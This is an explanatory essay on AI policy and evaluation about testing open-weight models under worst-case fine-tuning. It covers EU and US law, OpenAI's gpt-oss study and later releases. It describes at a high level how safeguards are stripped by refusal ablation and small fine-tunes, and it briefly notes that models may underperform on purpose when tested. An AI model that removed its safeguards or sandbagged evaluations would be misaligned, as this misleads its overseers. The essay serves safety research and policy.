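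For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations. Hardly anyone who removes safeguards will come near that. Researchers who undid much of a model's refusal training with 100 harmless examples used a tiny fraction of that compute. A modification can therefore greatly change a model's risk while staying far below the threshold. A modifier who does cross it with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

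The computing test sensibly spares a hospital that adapts a model to its notes from running a biosecurity evaluation. But it also exempts someone who removes the model's safeguards, leaving only the original developer with a duty to test under these rules. The Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge could rule based on the change in risk instead of the computing test.

A developer outside Europe may have another way to shift the duty, which is to explicitly exclude the EU from its model's permitted uses. According to the Future of Life Institute, if a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider. By then the weights are public, so it is too late for that company to test the model before release.

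### What the Commission can enforce

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could only start enforcing them a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

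For open-weight models, the Commission's most useful power is to obtain access before or soon after release. Its staff, or experts working for it, could fine-tune the model and compare the result with the developer's report. Recalling a model achieves much less, because it doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. A large fine might still make the next developer test more carefully.

The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and to use its formal powers, including fines, only if those fail. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the Commission has been in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after cyber incidents involving their models, and that it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. These disputes mostly concern hosted models, so they aren't much evidence of how the Commission would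 treat a risky open release.

Time and staffing also limit it. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and they needn't retrain a model if that is infeasible and they document why. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The EU's Digital Omnibus delays the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but doesn't directly affect these powers.

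### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed a more direct duty on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol with a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered weapons causing mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and harms of similar gravity.

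SB 1047 also required the protocol to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications". Legislators defined these as changes to a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards. The developer had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. It also had to mitigate risks, and it couldn't release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm.

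The standard weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. In an early version, a capability counted as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers could avoid most duties only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had such a capability, taking later modification into account. The California Legislature changed the standard to "reasonable assurance". The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, a standard based on their conduct that doesn't require them to vouch for the outcome.

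Much of the opposition came from supporters of open weights. Meta and others argued that developers cannot control what strangers do with a published model, and that a duty to shut down dangerous models would be impossible to meet for copies on other people's computers. Legislators accepted the second point, and the final text requires developers to be able to shut down only the models and derivatives they control.

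They accepted part of the first by setting a threshold at which the modifier became the responsible developer. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed the bill, the threshold was fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. The computing threshold is 30% of the bill's threshold for the original training, close to the one-third that the Commission later chose, and hostile modifiers would likewise rarely reach it.

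The bill's final definition of a derivative had an odd gap. It included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it excluded a copy that someone fine-tuned for $500. It probably included a copy altered by abliteration, which removes refusals by editing the weights directly, because it also covered changes "unrelated to fine-tuning" and the bill defined fine-tuning as exposing the model to additional data. Legislators are very unlikely to have meant to hold developers responsible for one cheap method of removing refusals and not the other. The testing duty did not have this gap because it covered modification by any means.

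Other provisions would have affected open releases without mentioning them:

- A contract couldn't shift liability for a violation to the model's users, so a licence making downloaders responsible for misuse wouldn't have protected the developer.
- Information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere didn't count toward critical harm, which helped developers whose models added little to what was already public.
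- Developers had to consider guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, so the institute's voluntary draft on misuse would have had some legal weight.
- For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a $100 million model, that is $10 million and then $30 million.

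Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said it targeted models by size and cost, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored how people used them. He did not cite open weights as a reason. The open-weights objection clearly shaped the amendments, but its effect on the veto is harder to judge because the companies that raised it also lobbied against the bill on other grounds.

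### State laws since the veto

In September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower bill, California's *SB 53*, which enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report on it.

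SB 53 mentions modification, but mainly by the developer itself. For example, the computing power a company uses for later fine-tuning counts toward the law's threshold. The definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers open-weight releases without naming them. But the law doesn't require developers to find out what a malicious outsider could do by modifying the model. A company could publish a framework that never mentions worst-case fine-tuning and still comply. If its framework promises such a test, however, the company has an enforceable duty to carry it out.

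New York's RAISE Act was at first closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer's testing to consider whether someone could modify the model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, and it prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

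### Congress and the White House

No federal statute requires developers to test what their models could do after someone modifies them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them, but Congress hasn't passed it.

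In late April 2026, House lawmakers attended a demonstration of abliterated models, which have had their safeguards removed, WXXI News reports. The demonstration was given by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the Department of Homeland Security supports. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said he was frightened by how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market", though much of it is openly available on Hugging Face. WXXI News did not report any accompanying bill.

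If Congress acts, it could regulate the altered copies or the original release. Altered copies would be hard to control. A free tool called Heretic can abliterate a model with two lines of instructions in as little as a few minutes, and its creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that he is working to keep it available even if hosting platforms take the altered models down. A regulator could find the original developer much more easily, and the developer still controls the weights before release.

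## How is a worst-case fine-tuning test done, and how much can it show?

NIST and the European Commission leave developers to work out for themselves how to test a modified model. OpenAI has published one of the most detailed accounts of doing so. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on it. They call the retraining step malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The test had roughly these steps:

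1. Choose the domains in which misuse could do severe harm.
2. Describe the attacker, including skill, data and budget.
3. Train the model to stop refusing.
4. Train it further on tasks from the chosen domain, with tools such as a web browser.
5. Compare its scores with those of existing open and closed models and, where possible, human experts.
6. Decide whether to release the weights.

### The attacker a developer has in mind

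OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity. They skipped self-improvement because gpt-oss wasn't close to the framework's "High" level there, and they thought a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to change that.

In its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a seven-figure computing budget (at least $1 million). It also assumed that this attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch, which is sensible because anyone who could build one wouldn't need to download gpt-oss. But a reassuring result against this attacker is weak evidence about what an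 intelligence agency, which can spend far more, could do with the same weights.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. He wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Otherwise, a developer that got an alarming result could decide afterward that its imagined attacker was unrealistic. Medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial for a similar reason.

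OpenAI's description is fairly clear about skill, infrastructure and money, but gives no team size or time limit. The missing time limit matters more, because people who download the weights can work on them for years.

### What refusals hide

Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on ordinary benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

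Methods that take far fewer resources also work. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on only 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They also tried refusal ablation, the weight-editing technique behind the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. They wanted to measure the "safety gap", the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

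Ideally, experts would grade both versions' answers to real weapons questions, but Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be dangerous. They instead multiplied the share of harmful requests a model complies with by its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of mostly harmless knowledge related to weapons work. A model therefore scores high only if it both has the relevant knowledge and complies with harmful requests.

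They ran this on Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The Llama models' accuracy in biology rose with size, from around 55% to around 85%. Compliance was typically below 5% before they removed the safeguards and as high as 95% afterward. If we take 5% and 95% as the compliance rates for every size, the calculation goes like this:

| Model | Accuracy | As released | Safeguards removed | Safety gap |
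|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Llama | 55% | 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 | 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52 | about 0.50 |
| Largest Llama | 85% | 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 | 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81 | about 0.77 |

A developer that tested only the released versions would see almost no difference between the two models, although the larger one knows far more. The gap between results with and without safeguards widens with size because larger models have more knowledge for refusals to hide. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, so the models already had the knowledge.

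The two families may not be representative. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that their measure is only a proxy, which exaggerates the danger if models are worse at real weapons questions than at harmless related ones. The result also depends on how the safeguards are removed. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in bigger models, while refusal ablation barely lowered it. A tester who used only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate what a model can do without its safeguards.

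The safety gap also leaves out any capabilities an attacker could add through further training. Step 4 is meant to measure these, and it was the expensive part of OpenAI's study.

### Biology

To make gpt-oss better at biology, Wallace and colleagues gave it more reinforcement learning on public and internal biology questions. They let it use a web browser during this training because OpenAI had previously found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they also had o3, a stronger hosted OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols for gpt-oss to find. They note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to put this data together.

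They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The o3 version approximates what an attacker could get from a hosted model by getting past its refusals or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
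|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print, multiple choice | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Within noise of all three |
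| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an unpublished protocol went wrong | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | Worse | Better than all three |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline. The retrained version still scored below the experts on the two protocol tests, even with training data aimed at that weakness. Most of the overall improvement came from removing the refusals and adding a browser.

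OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

Small differences in these scores don't mean much. Zhang puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind o3 on the tacit-knowledge test, while Wallace and colleagues put their retrained model one point ahead. The two figures may refer to different versions of gpt-oss, but some of the study's confidence intervals are several points wide.

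A bigger problem is that all four tests in the table are written exams, and most of them use harmless questions. A model that spots a mistake in a protocol might help a novice grow a virus, or the novice might still fail because he can't keep cell cultures alive. An uplift trial, which compares how well people do with and without a model, would come closer to showing whether the model helps.

### Hacking

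Retraining improved gpt-oss much less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 of these, mostly at high school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had a command-line terminal and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that published the solutions.

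The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The tests also included five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on these unless it received hints.

This is partly because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The retrained model didn't try it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools, and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which had little to do with hacking knowledge.

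To raise the score further, the researchers trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best one. Neither method added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that many when privately searching open-source code for flaws, but on a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

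The cyber result could mean either that gpt-oss had little hidden hacking ability or that OpenAI's methods didn't bring it out. Better software around a model can reduce weaknesses like poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which systems that kept track of progress and delegated subtasks did better, but they used simpler ones. I would therefore put less weight on the cyber result than on the biology result, where retraining clearly changed what the model did.

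### From the scores to the release

OpenAI made an absolute and a relative argument for releasing gpt-oss. The absolute argument was that the retrained model fell below the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and it inferred that retrained gpt-oss was too because the retrained model scored lower than o3 on most tests.

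This inference depends on the judgment about o3 being correct, and there wasn't much room for error. In July 2025, a few weeks before the release, OpenAI started treating another of its hosted products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The threshold for High therefore lay between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, and retrained gpt-oss was close to o3.

The relative part of the test estimates marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing open models. Wallace and colleagues emphasized this more than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company can do little once the weights are public. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier.

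OpenAI retrained only its own model, gpt-oss, because it didn't have the capacity to do the same to the competing models. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it probably was, which errs on the side of caution. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could do the reverse, retraining competitors' models thoroughly and its own lightly, and a reader who saw only the final scores wouldn't notice.

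Wallace and colleagues also want developers to consider absolute risk, because small increases across many releases could together reach the High level. Tse and colleagues similarly worry that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later. They use DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still easy to jailbreak.

Wallace and colleagues say that their results "contributed to" the release decision, alongside threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. The abstract for the ICLR machine-learning conference, under the same title, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, has a different last sentence, which is that the results led the researchers to believe that the net new harm from the release is limited. This is a stronger claim than the original one about capabilities, and harm has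 to be inferred because the experiments measured test scores.

OpenAI never published a score that would have stopped the release. Step 6 was a judgment, and outsiders can check the evidence behind it but not whether the company would have held a worse result to the same standard.

### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked outside experts to examine the method before it ran the final experiments. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which published an account of its review in October 2025. OpenAI showed the reviewers an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a hosted model it had put through the same kind of retraining.

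METR's review was narrow. METR could recommend better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, or additional tests, as long as they concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and METR did not assess the model as a whole.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. Whether a model counted as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on this one test, as did the argument that gpt-oss was safe because it was weaker than o3.

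In response, OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and retested all the models. It added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data so that the retrained model would practice the skill that mattered most. It also described the assumed attacker, published results from the model with only its refusals removed, and showed, for only one evaluation, how scores changed with more computing power per question.

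OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, plus an urgent one that it considered partly addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI adopted five of the seven proposals for drawing out more capability but only two of the six for additional tests. It gave METR reasons for those it turned down.

OpenAI only partly addressed the most important recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Setting thresholds in advance is useful because it prevents a company from changing them after seeing the results, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that its thresholds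 stayed the same.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one, which it says didn't change its conclusions. The review is good evidence that outside criticism improved the test, but weak evidence that the release was safe, since METR wasn't asked about that.

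### Why the result is a lower bound

If a developer can retrain a model to do something dangerous, an attacker could too, but an attacker might also succeed where the developer failed. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

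Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much a weaker test can miss. They made 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using eight "unlearning" methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that only changed the prompts and six that tampered with the model itself, including fine-tuning.

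The original model answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. After one of the unlearning methods, it answered 24% correctly. The best prompt attack raised the score to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. A developer that tested this model only with prompts would have thought most of the knowledge was gone.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, using no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps. It also matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's own private prompt attacks on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues compare fine-tuning tests to structural engineering, where builders test a structure under heavier loads than it should ever carry. Their results come from versions of a single small model and a multiple-choice test, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

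Fine-tuning tests can also miss weaknesses. One of the eight methods resisted fine-tuning much better than the rest, though it left the model barely able to write fluently. Only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised that model's score by more than 10 points. A tester who picked four of the nine attacks at random would, more often than not, have missed that one and reported that the model was robust.

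Wallace and colleagues list several reasons an attacker might get further than they did. Their training data was small and had gaps. For instance, it included many cryptography puzzles but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were basic. They also didn't pretrain the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't.

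A model might also underperform on purpose. One research priority in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer should publish its result as a lower bound and disclose its methods, including the prompts, tools and fine-tuning budget, so that others know what it did and didn't try. Independent testers also need funding and access, because they may find what the developer missed.

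A precise account of how to make a model more dangerous is useful to the people the test is meant to guard against. Wallace and colleagues sensibly published only high-level details and kept the retrained weights private, but this means outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. Auditors working under confidentiality could see more, as METR did, though the public then has to rely on their account.

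### How quickly a result goes out of date

Comparisons with other models go out of date especially quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A developer that compares its model with last year's competitors will overstate the risk it adds. Calling a model harmless because it trails the frontier can also be misleading, since four months gives defenders little time to prepare.

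In OpenAI's August 2025 study, the retrained gpt-oss couldn't complete even one simulated network attack without hints. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000. The models and tasks differ, so the results don't measure the progress of any one system, but they make it risky to assume that open models are still as weak at hacking as OpenAI found them.

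The gpt-oss study could still be right about gpt-oss, but other developers can't apply its conclusion to their own models. A claim that open models in general add little cyber risk would need newer evidence.

### How much testing is proportionate

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers designed most existing evaluation practices for closed models and that these practices miss risks particular to open weights. They propose approaches that fit open models better. Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one fulfilled all four of the approaches they label PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

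Proportionality also limits what a regulator can reasonably demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) examines how much information a test must provide to be worth requiring, and whether a less burdensome test would work as well. Researchers would need to record the costs of their evaluations as well as the results so that regulators could compare them.

Removing a model's refusals and testing it again takes little compute. The software that Dombrowski and colleagues published can do it for models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single server with eight high-end chips. It is also informative, because a test with the refusals in place reveals very little about an open model. Any developer of a reasonably capable open model should probably do at least this much.

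Training a model for new dangerous skills costs far more than removing its refusals, and the evidence on how much it adds is mixed. In OpenAI's study, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser, and extra cyber training did almost nothing. That may not justify a small developer skipping the extra training, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before release and may have had less left to gain than a model with a lighter training history. One study of one model is too little evidence to skip this training for a model near the frontier, where the consequences of being wrong are worst.

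A sensible rule would require the cheap test of every developer, and the expensive test only of those whose model, with its safeguards removed, comes close to the best open models or to a danger threshold. A weak score on the cheap test is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so a developer needs some margin when deciding that its model is too weak to need the expensive test, just as it does when deciding to release.

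### What developers can foresee

A developer can't test a method that doesn't exist yet. How far this excuses the developer under the standard of reasonable care depends on how specific its foresight has to be.

For example, researchers published refusal ablation in 2024, so a company that released a model in late 2023 couldn't have tested against it. But as Che and colleagues note, other researchers had already shown in 2023 that fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples could undo GPT-3.5's refusals. The company could therefore foresee that people would remove its model's refusals, though not the easiest way they would do it.

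Loss of refusals also has a limit. Once a model complies with every request, no new technique can make it more compliant, so a developer that tests a version with no refusals has already covered later removal methods. Those methods can still make removal easier or less damaging to the model.

Capability has no such limit. Wallace and colleagues didn't expect dramatic gains from their retraining, because gpt-oss had already been through so much of the same kind of training. That was reasonable given the methods OpenAI had in 2025, but a new kind of training could produce dramatic gains.

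Some of the growth in attackers' abilities is still predictable. If the price of a given amount of computing halved every two years, an attack that cost $4 million in 2025 would cost $1 million in 2029, even if no one found a better method, and many more people could afford it. Tools for running models on long tasks are also likely to improve. Developers can't say exactly how much these trends will add, but they can foresee them, which is why NIST asks developers to forecast such gains and leave a margin of safety.

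A prudent developer would also foresee well-intentioned modification, since companies fine-tune open models for specialist work all the time. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions about attackers excluded people with more resources, and gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The start-up means no harm, but an attacker could start from its model and skip the most expensive part of the work. Wallace and colleagues themselves mention that training for general science could produce dangerous skills as a byproduct. Testing for such modification might require a budget well beyond seven figures.

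A developer can't fairly be blamed for failing to test a training technique that nobody has thought of yet. But it could record the date of its test and the methods it used, so that others can judge whether the result still holds when a new technique appears. Anyone with enough computing power can then rerun the test, because the weights are public. A bad result wouldn't make it possible to recall the model, but testers could warn software maintainers, or companies that make DNA to order, that a model they had stopped worrying about has become more dangerous.

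## Which developers have tested this way before releasing weights?

Few developers have reported a worst-case fine-tuning test. Casper and colleagues, whose survey appeared in a journal in March 2026, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. The technical reports for most other leading open models didn't cover tampering.

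At least one more developer has since reported such a test. Thinking Machines Lab described one for Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in July 2026. Casper and colleagues' statement may still hold if read strictly, because the company says its models aren't the most capable at the frontier. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivals the best hosted models on some hacking tests. Z.AI held back the model's weights in August while it ran safety checks, but the model card (the document that describes a model to users) doesn't report a test of a modified version.

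### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a general-purpose model, on July 15 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone alter and redistribute it (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing on customization for now and offers Inkling for fine-tuning through its own service, Tinker. Modified versions are therefore the main point of the product, so testing only the released version would have missed most of what customers were going to run.

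In Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company lists internal evaluations, outside testing and a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities". The internal evaluations had three parts:

- Dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, where the company tested what the models know and whether they can put it to use in realistic settings.
- General misuse, including harmful requests to a model that is using tools.
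- Harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that look similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The pairs show whether a model refuses the right requests or simply refuses anything that sounds alarming.

On all three, both models scored in line with other open-weight models.

Thinking Machines gave four organizations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for model behavior, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage, and signs that the model could tell a test from real use. Only FAR.AI's work, on weapons and cybersecurity, covered the fields where OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss. Thinking Machines calls that work elicitation, which can mean either fine-tuning or better prompts.

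The fine-tuning study is the part that corresponds to OpenAI's test. NVIDIA, which also distributes Inkling, lists "refusal-suppressed variants" among the evaluations before release and says they served to estimate what the model could do with its safeguards removed. The testing therefore at least included removing the refusals, which takes little compute. The phrase "worst-case capabilities" suggests that the testers may also have trained the model on dangerous tasks. As with OpenAI's test, how much the study proves depends on the assumed attacker, the training data and the budget.

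Thinking Machines judged that releasing Inkling probably wouldn't add significantly to the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. The company says that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient," and it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customization or its accessibility could make a harmful ability easier to use. This was sensible, because a novice whose cell cultures keep dying might not know how to describe the problem to a text-only model but could show a photograph to one that accepts images.

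The company's release rule is to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. The rule's wording leaves the company to judge how much evidence is enough. The steps the company suggests taking before a public weight release include vetting defenders, access through a monitored API, and hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain the model on the developer's servers.

Hosted fine-tuning shows a developer how people retrain its model, which ordinary API access does not. Casper and colleagues note that a developer offering hosted fine-tuning as a step toward open release would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to observe realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. But an attacker who expects the weights to become public can wait for them, so the developer would mostly learn about attackers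 who don't wait.

Inkling didn't go through such a stage in public, since its weights and the Tinker service became available on the same day. Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small on July 15, however, and held its weights until after testing. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates the we release to July 30.

Thinking Machines is also offering grants for outside research. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* proposes an experiment that would fine-tune a model toward defensive security skills and measure how much the training helps defenders and how much it helps attackers. The results would matter for a company that sells customization, because a customer who trains a model to find bugs in its own software may also make the model better at attacking other software. The company warns that an apparent advantage for defenders might disappear under pressure from attackers, or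 might exist only because the model underperforms during testing.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Accounts differ on who could use the model in the meantime. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, written on the day of the announcement, reported that the model was already available to subscribers of Z.AI's coding plan, with API access to follow soon. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, wrote that security partners got access before it was broadened. If Interconnects is right, the partners either started before the announcement or had access at the same time as paying customers.

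Sources also differ slightly on when Z.AI released the weights. *GLM-5.3*, from noze, says Z.AI published them on August 25, three days before its deadline, which would make the delay eleven days. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners.

Much less is public about what anyone tested in that time. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports capability scores in coding, hacking and general work, with long notes on how Z.AI ran each benchmark. It has no results on refusals or biology, and none for a modified version of the model. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights once "safety evaluations and release preparations were complete", but that doesn't show what the evaluations measured. Z.AI may have tested a version fine-tuned for harm during the delay, but the model card doesn't mention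 one.

On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). These leads are under a point and come from single runs. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, far behind the two hosted models at 78.0 and 76.5 but well ahead of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at 24.4.

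Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. On the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks under the longer time limit, while GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June 16, solved 39. In effect, Z.AI has shown how much more dangerous further training can make a published model, and it took the company about two months.

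Z.AI's work is a useful check on the gpt-oss study, in which extra cyber training added almost nothing. Few attackers have Z.AI's staff, data or computers, and there is no evidence that a criminal group could repeat the work cheaply. But a well-funded state probably could by starting from GLM-5.2, which would let it skip pretraining. Developers therefore have little reason to assume that their own models will gain as little from cyber training as gpt-oss did.

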